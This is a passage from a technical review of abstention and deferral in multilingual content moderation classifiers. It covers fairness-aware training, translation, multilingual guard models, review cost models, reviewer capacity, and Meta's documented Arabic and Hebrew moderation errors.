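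Jones and colleagues had an easier task, because they used four groups on CivilComments, the smallest with 2,446 training examples, while Surana used at least 16, some with only a few hundred. They also kept the version of the classifier that was most accurate on its worst group, and used a larger language model than Surana did. A developer who tries group DRO should therefore check that it has equalized accuracy across groups, then plot each group's error against its automated share before relying on abstention.

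### Making a score mean the same in every group

Another approach is to train the classifier so that a given score corresponds to the same chance of harm in every group. This is the sufficiency criterion. If Φ(x) stands for the features the classifier extracts from message x, sufficiency requires that

P(harmful | Φ(x), group a) = P(harmful | Φ(x), group b) for all groups a and b.

A classifier can produce scores that are calibrated within every group if, once its features are known, the group adds no information about whether the message is harmful. Abstaining more then helps every group.

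Bu and colleagues turn the criterion into a penalty during training. They train an extra classifier for each group, all using the same features, and compare how well two of them predict each example's true label. One belongs to the example's own group and the other to a group drawn at random. The penalty is the average of

log(probability from the own group's classifier ÷ probability from the random group's classifier).

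Suppose the Swahili classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to a Swahili message's true label and the English classifier assigns 0.6. That message adds ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.41, to the penalty when the random draw picks English. If the group classifiers all agree, the penalty is zero. Training adjusts the features to reduce both this penalty and the ordinary loss.

Bu and colleagues compared the method with standard training and group DRO. Across the full range of automated shares, they measured accuracy and the gap in precision between two groups. On CivilComments, the groups were comments that mention Christianity and comments that don't.

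| Dataset | Area under accuracy curve: standard / group DRO / sufficiency | Area between groups' precision curves: standard / group DRO / sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.931 / 0.911 / 0.887 | 0.220 / 0.116 / 0.021 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 0.852 / 0.965 / 0.975 | 0.094 / 0.018 / 0.013 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 0.888 / 0.944 / 0.943 | 0.026 / 0.013 / 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device (X-rays) | 0.929 / 0.933 / 0.934 | 0.064 / 0.080 / 0.031 |

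The sufficiency penalty left the smallest precision gap on all four datasets, while group DRO widened the gap on CheXpert-device. The penalty reduced overall accuracy on Adult, where the researchers had made the task harder by keeping only 50 high earners of one sex. Both methods improved accuracy on CivilComments, but part of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. Standard training did surprisingly badly there, given that calling every comment harmless would be right 92% of the time in Surana's sample of the same collection.

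Precision also covers only the comments a classifier flags, so groups with similar precision may still differ widely in how much abuse it misses, for instance in toxic comments that mention Christianity.

### Making every group gain from abstention

Shah and colleagues state the goal directly for models that predict a quantity, such as medical costs. Their criterion, monotonic selective risk, requires that when the model accepts only cases with lower estimated uncertainty, its average squared error doesn't rise in any group:

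error(τ, d) ≤ error(τ′, d) for every group d whenever τ < τ′,

where τ is the highest uncertainty at which the model still makes a prediction.

They prove that sufficiency guarantees this. A weaker condition is also enough: cases with the same features have the same average outcome and the same variance in every group. This condition is easier to meet when predicting medical costs, but not when a classifier has two labels. If a message has probability p of being harmful, the variance is p(1 − p), so equal averages imply equal variances, and the weaker condition is the same as sufficiency.

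Shah and colleagues propose one training method for each condition. The first adds a sufficiency penalty, like that of Bu and colleagues, to a model that predicts the mean and variance together. The second trains one network to predict the outcome and another to predict the squared error. It penalizes each network when its group-specific versions do better than a version from a random group.

With the second method, error on the medical cost data tended to fall for both women and men as the model abstained more, instead of rising as it had before. The area under the error curve fell from 0.0129 to 0.0087 for women and from 0.0175 to 0.0120 for men. The benefit was less clear on the crime data. The first method reduced the area from 0.0345 to 0.0296 for communities where at least 20% of residents are Black, but results varied by almost that much from run to run. The gap between these communities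 and the others hardly changed, falling from 0.0309 to 0.0298.

All these training methods need examples labelled for both harm and group. For languages, the group label is easy to get, but examples labelled for harm are scarce in the languages where classifiers need to improve. For example, a penalty based on a Swahili classifier is of little use if there are too few labelled Swahili messages to train that classifier.

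### Translating messages into English first

Translation lets the operator use an existing classifier without new labels. Yao and colleagues used the language model gpt-5.4-mini to translate 50,000 digital-assistant requests from the other 50 languages into English, then sent the translations to the same three interfaces as before. The table shows results before and after translation, with a confidence threshold of 0.9 in every row but the last.

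| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired gap | 11.2 → 0.8 points | 11.7 → 1.0 points | 8.6 → 1.4 points |
| Languages with a detectably lower automated share than English | 45 → 3 | 44 → 8 | 47 → 8 |
| Automated share in Swahili | 36% → 58% | 41% → 72% | 48% → 76% |
| Lowest automated share in any language | 27% → 45% | 33% → 57% | 48% → 60% |
| Selective error in Swahili | 5.8% → 7.1% | 5.2% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.1% |
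| English lead in automated share at 5% selective error | 17.3 → 13.7 points | 18.0 → 6.7 points | 18.9 → 10.8 points |

Translation nearly closed the paired gap. After translation, the automated shares for Swahili and Javanese were within about 3 points of English, and Khmer had the lowest share on all three interfaces.

The test might overstate how much translation helps, because the requests were originally in English and translating them back could recover the originals. About 18% of the translations matched the English original, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. But the gap still shrank when the researchers excluded these, and when they used only the half of the translations that least resembled the originals.

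Translation also helped with requests that native speakers had written in five African languages. It raised the automated share from 60% to 78% on gpt-6-luna, from 43% to 81% on Microsoft's model and from 66% to 85% on Perplexity's. Accuracy rose by 5 to 22 points.

English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points when each language had its own threshold for 5% selective error. The paired gap counts only requests that the classifier gets right in both languages, so it excludes mistakes introduced by translation, while the error target includes them. A mistranslated request can read like ordinary English, and the classifier may confidently misclassify it. This could explain why selective error in Swahili rose on two of the interfaces, though the extra requests that the classifier handled automatically after translation may also have been harder.

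### What translation can lose in moderation

Intent detection is an easy case for translation because a request to set an alarm contains little slang or insult to lose. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that harmful text is harder. It used language models to translate safety examples from English into other languages, and they tended to turn terse or slangy messages into formal, complete sentences. To counter this, its developers had the model first describe each message's tone and register, then keep them in the translation.

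Some translators refused to translate harmful text. One refusal, written in Swahili, got past an English keyword filter and entered the data labelled as harmless. Another translator produced repetitive text in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. If a live system translated messages before classifying them, the classifier might receive "I can't help with that" in place of a threat. It would probably label the message harmless with high confidence, and no confidence threshold would catch the error. The system should treat refusals and garbled translations as reasons to defer.

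Translating a slur from another language as an English slur could cause false positives when speakers are using a reclaimed term among themselves, since guards already handle reclaimed slurs poorly in English. Replacing it with a neutral word could hide abuse. The better choice depends on who is speaking to whom, and a translator that sees only one message usually lacks that information.

Translation errors affect ordinary words too. A mistake like the one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car" could also happen when translating into English, and the classifier would then receive only the harmless version.

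Translation also does little for speakers of African American English or Singlish, who already write in English. A system could rewrite their messages in standard English, but it would first have to recognize the dialect, and rewriting could remove the cues that a word is meant in a friendly way.

### Training guard models on many languages

A guard trained on several languages can read messages directly. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) describe a small guard that serves 100 languages after training on 13. They translated a set of safety prompts into all 100 languages and averaged the internal representations of each language's prompts in XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They used these averages to sort the languages into eight clusters, chose one or two widely used languages from each, and trained the guard on about 30,000 examples translated into those languages.

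The larger of its two versions had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 languages it had not been trained on, including Javanese, Hausa and Pashto. Training on one language seems to help with related ones. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard scored slightly higher than one trained on Sindhi.

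These averages are a poor measure of false positives. One of the six test sets, StrongREJECT, contains only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. Another, from JailbreakBench, is half harmful and half harmless, and flagging everything would score 66.7. On that set, CREST scored 78.1 in English and 68.6 in Thai, a much larger gap than in the averages.

The non-English tests were also machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of naturally written material about cultural harms, the larger version of CREST scored only 56.8. On a set of messages in Indian languages, it scored 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on English translations, while PolyGuard scored 91.4 on the translations. For these messages, translating and then using a guard that is strong in English worked better by F1 than using CREST on the originals.

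F1 also doesn't measure whether confidence works equally well across languages. The classifier fine-tuned on every language in the digital-assistant data shares its base model with CREST's smaller version. It had a small paired gap but made more errors than the commercial interfaces. Training in every language can therefore even out confidence across languages without making the automated decisions safe.

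### When the script itself looks harmful

Multilingual training can itself introduce bias. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful examples. The guard learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and flagged a Chinese sentence meaning "the weather is nice today" with nearly full confidence.

The developers fixed the training data by translating examples in pairs. Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one that uses similar vocabulary on the same topic but has a legitimate purpose. For instance, a request to make a chemical weapon might be paired with a question about the treaty that bans such weapons. They translated both prompts from English into 46 other languages, so a prompt's script no longer predicted its label. About 779,000 of the roughly 1.25 million training and evaluation examples are in languages other than English.

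The fix doesn't cover harmful requests that are disguised, for instance as role play or authorized research. The developers didn't translate those examples, so the guard may recognize such disguises less well outside English. Balanced labels also don't guarantee that translations keep their meaning, or that confidence ranks decisions equally well in each language.

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, tried to cover more local harms, such as abuse related to caste or religion. They trained a guard on English and ten languages of the Indian subcontinent, with about 25,000 examples per language. They report that it refused none of the 250 harmless but sensitive prompts in XSTest, a common test of excessive caution. With so few prompts, a true false-positive rate of about 1% is still plausible. They used Google Translate to translate the examples about local culture from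 Hindi into the other languages, so these examples may miss harms specific to Tamil or Malayalam speakers.

### When a group threshold is still useful

If training achieved sufficiency, separate thresholds would add little, because a given score would correspond to the same chance of error in every group. An operator might still want them if errors or delays do more harm in one language than in another, or to automate the same share of messages in each group, even if error rates then differ. The case for separate thresholds is stronger with group DRO, because it aims for equal accuracy over all messages, and two groups can still have different error rates above the same confidence threshold.

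Translation also leaves a gap in error rates when languages share a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, selective error on gpt-6-luna was 7.1% in translated Swahili and 5.1% in English. On Perplexity's model, it was 6.1% and 3.6%. A stricter threshold for translated Swahili could bring its error rates closer to those in English, but the classifier would then automate fewer requests. Combining the two remedies doesn't remove English's lead at 5% selective error, because that comparison already uses separate thresholds.

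If a multilingual guard scores all messages in one language somewhat too high, a separate threshold for that language can correct the shift. But no threshold can distinguish a harmless sentence about the weather from a real threat if both get the same score. The operator should therefore improve the classifier or translator first, then fit any group thresholds.

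## Choosing what happens to a deferred message

Deferring a message is worthwhile only if what happens next works out better, on average, than letting the classifier decide. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, what a review costs, how accurate the reviewers are, and whether they have time to read the message. The evidence on moderation below comes mostly from English comments and tweets, often with simulated reviewers. Other results come from tasks such as predicting river temperatures or reoffending.

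### When a review is worth its cost

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compares the average costs of three actions for a comment that has a probability p of being harmful:

- Leaving it up costs C_fn × p, where C_fn is the cost of a miss.
- Removing it costs C_fp × (1 − p), where C_fp is the cost of a false positive.
- Sending it to a reviewer who always decides correctly costs C_h, the price of the review.

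Review is the cheapest action when C_h is lower than both of the other costs, which means

C_h ÷ C_fn < p < 1 − C_h ÷ C_fp.

Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 10, a false positive as 5 and a review as 1. The operator should then review messages with a probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.8. At a probability of 0.4, the expected loss is 4 for leaving the message up, 3 for removing it and 1 for reviewing it. At 0.05, the expected loss for leaving it up is only 0.5, so a review isn't worthwhile.

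The classifier in this example needs 90% confidence to leave a message up but only 80% to remove it. A single confidence threshold can't capture this difference, as Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. They studied a classifier that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon, and set the penalty for a miss at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With perfect reviewers, a day that the classifier calls safe is worth reviewing if the chance of error is above 1%, while a day that it calls dangerous is worth reviewing only if that chance is above 33%.

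Review saves the most when leaving a message up and removing it have the same expected cost, which happens at p = C_fp ÷ (C_fn + C_fp). In the moderation example, this is p = 1/3, where either action has an expected cost of 3.33. If a review costs more than 3.33, the operator should skip review, remove messages above 1/3 and leave the rest up. However costly misses become, a review is never worth more than 5, because the operator can always remove the message instead, at an expected cost of at most 5.

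As in Casacuberta and Kanade's work, these formulas don't include the sender's language. If the scores are accurate and the costs are the same in English and Swahili, it is best to defer messages scoring between 0.1 and 0.8 in both languages, even if 10% of English messages and 40% of Swahili ones fall in that range.

A different review band for Swahili makes sense if the classifier's Swahili scores are miscalibrated. For example, if an operator reviews messages with a 10% to 80% chance of harm, and Swahili scores of 0.2 and 0.9 correspond to those chances, the operator should review Swahili messages that score between 0.2 and 0.9.

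The cost of review can also differ between languages. If a Swahili review costs 2 because few reviewers read the language, the best band narrows to between 0.2 and 0.6. The classifier should then abstain less in Swahili, even though it is no more accurate there. This policy minimizes total cost, but it may be unfair to Swahili speakers, who would get more automatic errors because the operator had hired too few people who read their language.

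### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewer accuracy is another reason for the band to differ. If reviewers are right with probability a, Yu and colleagues add the expected cost of their errors:

cost of review = C_h + (1 − a) × (C_fn × p + C_fp × (1 − p)).

At p = 0.4, deferring to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 1.7, compared with 1 for a reviewer who is always right. With the same losses as before, the deferral band shrinks quickly as the reviewer's accuracy falls.

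| Reviewer accuracy | Probability of harm at which review pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 to 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.22 to 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| 65% or less | Never |

The formula uses the same reviewer error rate for harmful and harmless messages, but reviewers who don't know a dialect may mostly err by removing harmless ones. Suppose they miss 5% of harmful messages in the dialect and remove 30% of harmless ones. If p is the probability that a message is harmful, the expected cost of review is 1 + 0.05 × 10p + 0.30 × 5(1 − p), or 2.5 − p. Review is then the best choice only when p is between 0.23 and 0.63. Messages with p between 0.10 and 0.23 are better left up, although they should go to review if the reviewer is accurate.

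If accuracy is all that matters, deferring helps exactly when reviewers are more accurate than the classifier on the deferred messages. The accuracy reviewers need can vary widely. In the intent-detection tests by Yao and colleagues, gpt-6-luna was right on only about half of the Swahili requests it would have deferred, so reviewers would have needed to be right only slightly more often than that. The river classifier was right on 93% of one set of deferred days, and review improved accuracy only once the simulated reviewers' accuracy passed a threshold somewhere between 90% and 95%.

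*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reports a similar limit for tasks such as predicting loan defaults and equipment failures. Human review saved money only when reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. When the cost of a miss rose tenfold, from 5 to 50, the highest price worth paying for a review rose about fivefold, from 0.82 to 4.35.

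A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of normal mammograms early in the morning but 72% late in the morning. The paper's method tracks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were right and adjusts how much the classifier defers. It beat methods that ignore time on three tasks, including hate-speech detection, though the reviewers were simulated. A moderation team could use it only if someone promptly checked a sample of reviewers' decisions.

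### Learning where reviewers are reliable

A classifier can learn from past decisions which cases reviewers handle well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this learning to defer. Ordinary methods for training a classifier to abstain charge the same penalty for every deferral, as if reviewers were equally reliable on every case. Learning to defer instead minimizes the sum over training examples of

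(1 − s) × classifier's loss + s × (reviewer's loss + γ),

where s is 1 if the classifier defers and 0 if it decides, and γ is a fixed cost of deferring. If the reviewer's loss is the same on every example, this is equivalent to ordinary abstention. But if reviewers often misjudge posts in one dialect, deferring those posts becomes expensive, and the classifier learns to decide more of them itself, even when it is unsure.

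Madras and colleagues tested this on predicting reoffending and patients' health, with simulated decision-makers who had information the classifier lacked. In one test, they reversed 30% of the decision-maker's judgements about one group. The classifier learned to defer fewer cases from that group and more from the rest. The best combinations of classifier and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone, without reducing accuracy for the least accurate subgroup.

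Adding a fair reviewer to a classifier does not guarantee a fair system. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives an example from 24,783 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language. A simulated reviewer chose the right label with 90% probability, whether or not a tweet was in African American English. The classifier's false-positive rate was 23 percentage points higher for African American English than for other tweets, and the reviewer's was 3 points higher. When the system chose between them by comparing their confidence, the combined system's gap was 45 points.

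Confident errors could produce this result. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 50% of harmless tweets in African American English and 27% of other harmless tweets. If it is confident about its errors in the first group but unsure about those in the second, reviewers might cut the rates to 47% and 2%. Fewer harmless tweets would be flagged in both groups, but the gap between them would grow from 23 to 45 percentage points. An operator therefore has to audit the final decisions, including those made by reviewers, and not just the classifier.

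Assigning posts to reviewers who know the dialect is another option, but the evidence for it is weak. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) describes a test with 40 simulated reviewers, 10 of them mainly experienced with African American English. Matching reviewers to posts gave 82% to 83% accuracy, compared with 79% for random assignment. Most of the gain was on posts in other dialects. On posts in African American English, accuracy was 88% to 90% with matching and 87% with random assignment, a difference well within the variation between runs. In a related simulation, *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021), a system that learned to classify posts and choose reviewers at the same time was more accurate than the classifier alone in both dialect groups.

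### When there are more messages than reviewers can read

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 messages a day in each of two languages and defers 10% in the first and 40% in the second. If a reviewer can handle 500 messages a day, the first language needs 20 reviewers and the second needs 80. If the platform hires 20 reviewers for each, the second team reads 10,000 of its 40,000 messages and its backlog grows by 30,000 a day. After a week, 210,000 messages are waiting, which is three weeks' work for that team.

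If the platform waits only a day before applying a default action, it applies that action to three in four of the deferred messages in the second language. That is 30% of all messages in that language, compared with none in the first, even though the platform uses the same threshold and the same number of reviewers for both.

The gap could be larger in practice. At the review rates Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues measured for their hate-speech pipeline, 100,000 posts a day would need 28 reviewers in English, 60 in mixed Tamil and English, and 128 in Tamil.

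Tonneau and colleagues estimated what Twitter's reviewers could achieve, using staffing figures that the company, by then called X, reported in 2023. They calculated the number of tweets a team can review in a day as

reviewers × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet.

In one simulation, reviewers started with tweets that a classifier rated as likely to be hateful and that were already drawing engagement. The simulation assumed that each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour and that three people review each tweet, which works out to about 267 tweets per reviewer in an eight-hour day. This prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets on average across six languages. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Arabic needed at least ten times as many reviewers as German for comparable protection, because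 of its volume of tweets and the quality of its classifier.

Three reviewers per tweet is a cautious assumption, and the same staff could review more tweets if each needed only one reviewer. The shortage of reviewers is also partly a choice, since Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

A fixed review band does not change with the length of the queue. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose a rule that takes the queue into account. It defers a post only if the expected loss from deciding automatically, added up over the time people will see the post and suitably weighted, is larger than the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts. They estimate that delay by the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that, when posts stay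 visible for a long time, this rule performs much better than leaving all decisions to either the classifier or people, although they assume that reviewers are always right.

In the cost model, a longer queue has the same effect as a higher review cost. At a review cost of 2, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and at 3 it runs only from 0.3 to 0.4. In the second language above, the operator would narrow the band until it held 10% of messages instead of 40%. The system would still decide the other 30,000 messages automatically, but it would remove or allow each one according to its score instead of applying the same default to all of them, as it would with an overloaded queue.

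Yu and colleagues show that when review capacity is limited, the best policy is to review the messages with the largest expected saving. In the moderation example, a perfect review of a message at p = 0.35 saves 2.25, because removing the message has an expected loss of 3.25 and reviewing it has a loss of 1. At p = 0.75 the saving is only 0.25. Each additional reviewer therefore saves less than the one before.

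They also tested a cautious rule that sets the classifier's chance of error to at least 50% on any case unlike its training data. When they applied the river classifier to ten other measuring stations, this rule sent every case to review. It had the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and could handle every case. Deferring every message in an untested language depends on the same conditions, and 20 reviewers could read only 10,000 of 100,000 messages a day.

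### Costly errors and disputed messages

An operator might want people to review the messages on which an automatic mistake would be most serious, or those on which people disagree, such as satire and reclaimed slurs. Yadav found that these two goals require different signals. The study used a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and 142,658 English comments from the Civil Comments collection, each with the share of annotators who called it toxic.

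One signal was how close the model's probability of toxicity was to 0.5. The other came from asking the model six further questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or obscene. For each answer with probability q, Yadav calculated the entropy,

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when q is 0.5. The average over the six questions is high when the model is unsure about several of them.

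| How the system chooses comments for review | AUROC for finding the most disputed quarter | Average cost over all automated shares |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability closest to 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Most uncertainty over the six questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| At random | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Perfect knowledge of the costs | – | 0.417 |

The six questions were far better than random selection at finding disputed comments, but the resulting penalty was hardly any lower. This is because Yadav set the penalty at 5 for a miss, 1 for a false positive and 0.5 for a review, so review helps only when the probability that a comment is toxic is between 0.1 and 0.5. If half of the annotators call a comment toxic, removing it carries an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as a review.

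The first signal did well partly by luck. With these costs, review saves the most near p = 1/6. The model's scores ran too high, and comments that it scored at 0.5 had been called toxic by only about 24% of annotators. Choosing scores near 0.5 therefore picked out comments fairly close to 1/6. After Yadav corrected the scores, choosing those closest to 0.5 was worse than random. Ranking comments by the cost of the cheaper automatic action,

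min(C_fn × p, C_fp × (1 − p)),

worked about as well as the original signal, with an average cost of 0.505. An operator with calibrated scores should use this ranking, because scores in another language may not be wrong in the same convenient way.

The better signal also depends on the penalties. The raw score did better whenever the penalty for a miss was at least three times that for a false positive, and the six questions did better when it was twice as large, as in the 10, 5 and 1 example. But on 7,599 posts from a hate-speech dataset, using the questions to identify disputed posts was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. Yadav also treats the share of annotators who judged a message harmful as the probability of harm, so an even split over values counts as a 50% chance of a mistake.

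Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, took an earlier route to the same problem. They trained a classifier to predict both whether an English comment is toxic and how much annotators disagree about it. If a share v of annotators call a comment toxic, disagreement is

1 − 2 × |v − 0.5|,

which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. Conformal prediction then gives a set of labels and a range for the disagreement. A comment goes to review if the set contains both labels or if the top of the range passes a level that the moderators choose.

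Predicting disagreement as well as toxicity raised the classifier's F1 only slightly, from 71.6 to at most 72.5. The predictions of disagreement were also imprecise. Ranges that contained the true value about 90% of the time spanned at least 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Catching 85% to 95% of the disputed comments also meant flagging 40% to 80% of the others, depending on the version. Few moderation teams could review that many extra comments.

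The choice of signal matters for dialects because annotators may disagree about a friendly use of a reclaimed slur. With Yadav's costs, the lowest-cost policy removes, without review, any comment with a probability of harm above 0.5. An operator who wants people to judge posts with reclaimed slurs has to reserve review time for them, preferably with reviewers who know the dialect.

### When nobody reviews the message in time

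Suppose 20% of the 30,000 messages left unread each day are harmful. With the earlier costs, blocking them all costs 24,000 × 5 = 120,000, allowing them all costs 6,000 × 10 = 60,000, and reviewing them would have cost 30,000. Blocking them all costs less than allowing them all only if more than a third are harmful, so the best default can differ between languages that share a threshold. If the scores are accurate, blocking messages that score above 1/3 and allowing the rest costs no more than blocking or allowing them all, and usually less. For an under-validated group, the operator first needs a labelled sample of deferred messages to estimate how many are harmful.

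| Default action | Public post | AI chat |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Prevents harm, but silences a harmless sender until a review or appeal | Prevents harm, but denies a harmless user an answer; the user can rephrase at once |
| Allow | Harm grows with each view, but the platform can remove the post later | The chatbot can't take back an answer the user has read |
| Limit | Followers can see the post, but the platform doesn't recommend it | The chatbot gives general information or asks what the user needs |
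| Ask a second model | A delay of minutes may be acceptable | The model has to decide within seconds |

Limiting a post's visibility is better than both leaving it up and removing it only if the share of harm it prevents is larger than the share of removal's damage it does to harmless senders. If both shares are half, its expected loss is the average of the losses from leaving the post up and removing it, which is never lower than the smaller of the two. If limiting instead prevents 80% of the harm and does 30% as much damage to a harmless sender as removal would, its expected loss at p = 1/3 is 1.67, half that of leaving the post up or removing it. A perfect review still has a lower expected loss, so limiting a post makes most sense while the post waits for review.

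Twitter's policy allowed it to limit the reach of hateful tweets, but Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that it did so for the most severe ones. Violent hate got no less engagement in its first ten minutes than comparable tweets. They had no view counts, and they could have missed limits applied after those ten minutes. Senders may also not notice that their reach was limited, as they usually would if a message were removed, and then they can't appeal.

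The formula for imperfect reviewers also applies to a second model, with a price close to zero. A model that is right on 80% of deferred messages is worth using when p is between 0.11 and 0.67, a wider range than for equally accurate human reviewers. But it has to be that accurate on the messages that are hard for the first model to classify. Two models trained mainly on English may make the same mistakes in Swahili, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

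A guard model may also be a poor second check for ordinary toxicity. On 435 English comments, Yadav found that five guard models had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.83, while specialized toxicity classifiers scored 0.88 to 0.97. Most of the specialized classifiers were trained on the collection the comments came from, which gave them an advantage.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tried a different second check. They ran the same model on English and Tamil-English versions of each post, and sent the post to review if their pipeline treated the two differently. For the mixed-language posts, the share of hateful posts allowed fell from 1.1% to 0.3%, and the share of harmless posts flagged fell from 10.4% to 4.6%, while reviews rose from 29.7% to 35.5%. The researchers already had the English originals, but a live system would have to translate each post.

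In AI chat, a person can rarely review a message while the user waits, so the default matters even more. The best default depends on the subject. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false positive, as might be the case for questions about weapons, blocking does less expected harm whenever the chance that the message is harmful exceeds about 1%. For a question about the safe dose of a medicine, a refusal can also do harm. If a miss and a false positive are equally harmful, blocking does less expected harm only when that chance exceeds 50%. An operator that blocks every uncertain message in a language treats questions about medicine as cautiously as questions about weapons.

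## What cautious defaults have cost speakers of poorly tested languages

The best-documented cases come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In May 2021 it wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and in October 2023 it required much less confidence to hide comments from the Palestinian territories than comments from elsewhere. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, it lacked classifiers for the main local languages, and abuse stayed up. None of the accounts below gives both false-positive and miss rates for a language, so it is largely unknown how much harm wrongful removals and missed abuse caused.

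### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

When fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for an independent study of possible bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR, which examined internal data and individual cases, interviewed staff and affected people, and published its review in September 2022.

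BSR found that Meta wrongly removed some posts and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. After adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine, it found more wrongful removals and penalties in Arabic, where Meta's systems also detected possible violations at a much higher rate. More violating posts stayed up in Hebrew, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the preceding weeks.

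More wrongful removals per user do not prove that the Arabic classifier had a higher error rate. Suppose that, for every 1,000 users, Meta removes 100 Arabic posts and 20 Hebrew ones, and that 10% of the removals are wrong in each language. Arabic speakers then lose ten harmless posts and Hebrew speakers lose two. The harm is unequal, but a more accurate Arabic classifier would only partly remedy it. BSR had no data on how common violations were in each language, so it could not say how many removals to expect.

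BSR suspected that the classifiers were less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the training labels came from reviewers who often lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge to judge it. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers to handle them.

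Some of the harm came from content rules and a human error rather than from classifiers, so a different confidence threshold would not have prevented it. Meta's rules against praising designated terrorist organisations affected Palestinians heavily because Hamas governed Gaza, and the rules made no exception for praising its work as a government. The error occurred when a worker at an outsourcing firm added #AlAqsa to a block list while copying names from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results.

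A wrongful removal could also make a user's later posts less visible, because removals added strikes to the account. The strikes stayed in place if the user did not appeal. BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them. It found unintentional bias but no evidence of intentional bias.

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 as fully implemented and one as in progress, and said it would take no further action on four. One of those four was to track the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. In November 2024, three and a half years after the fighting, Meta began using a system that directs Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update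 gives no error rates from before or after the change. Meta says that publishing its response does not mean it accepts BSR's findings.

### What the leaked 77% figure means

A much-quoted error rate comes from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in July 2026 that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. But in *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021), the Associated Press reported that it was human moderators who flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time.

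Neither account makes clear what the 77% is a share of. It can hardly be all harmless Arabic posts, because Facebook would then have deleted most of what Arabic speakers wrote. It could instead be a share of removals. If Facebook removed 1,000 Arabic posts as terrorist content and 770 were harmless, 77% of the removals would be wrong. But if Arabic speakers wrote a million harmless posts in the same period, the false-positive rate would be below 0.1%. The figure also comes without an English equivalent, so it is evidence of poor moderation in Arabic but does not measure a gap between languages.

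Other leaked documents support the first conclusion. One reads, "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic." Facebook also found that nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed were wrong. This probably overstates the error rate for all takedowns, since people have more reason to appeal when their post was harmless.

According to the documents, Facebook also had too few suitable reviewers. Most of the Arabic moderators were Moroccan and struggled with the language's 30 or so dialects, and some relied on Google Translate. Facebook had very few moderators for the dialects of Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Libya, according to a 2021 document reported by the NZ Herald. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had spent two years recruiting more people who knew local dialects and topics, and said of Arabic, "We still have more work to do."

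### A lower threshold for the Palestinian territories

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that Meta first made its automatic filters stricter across the region. When a Meta manager found that hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, the company made the filters stricter again, but only for those territories.

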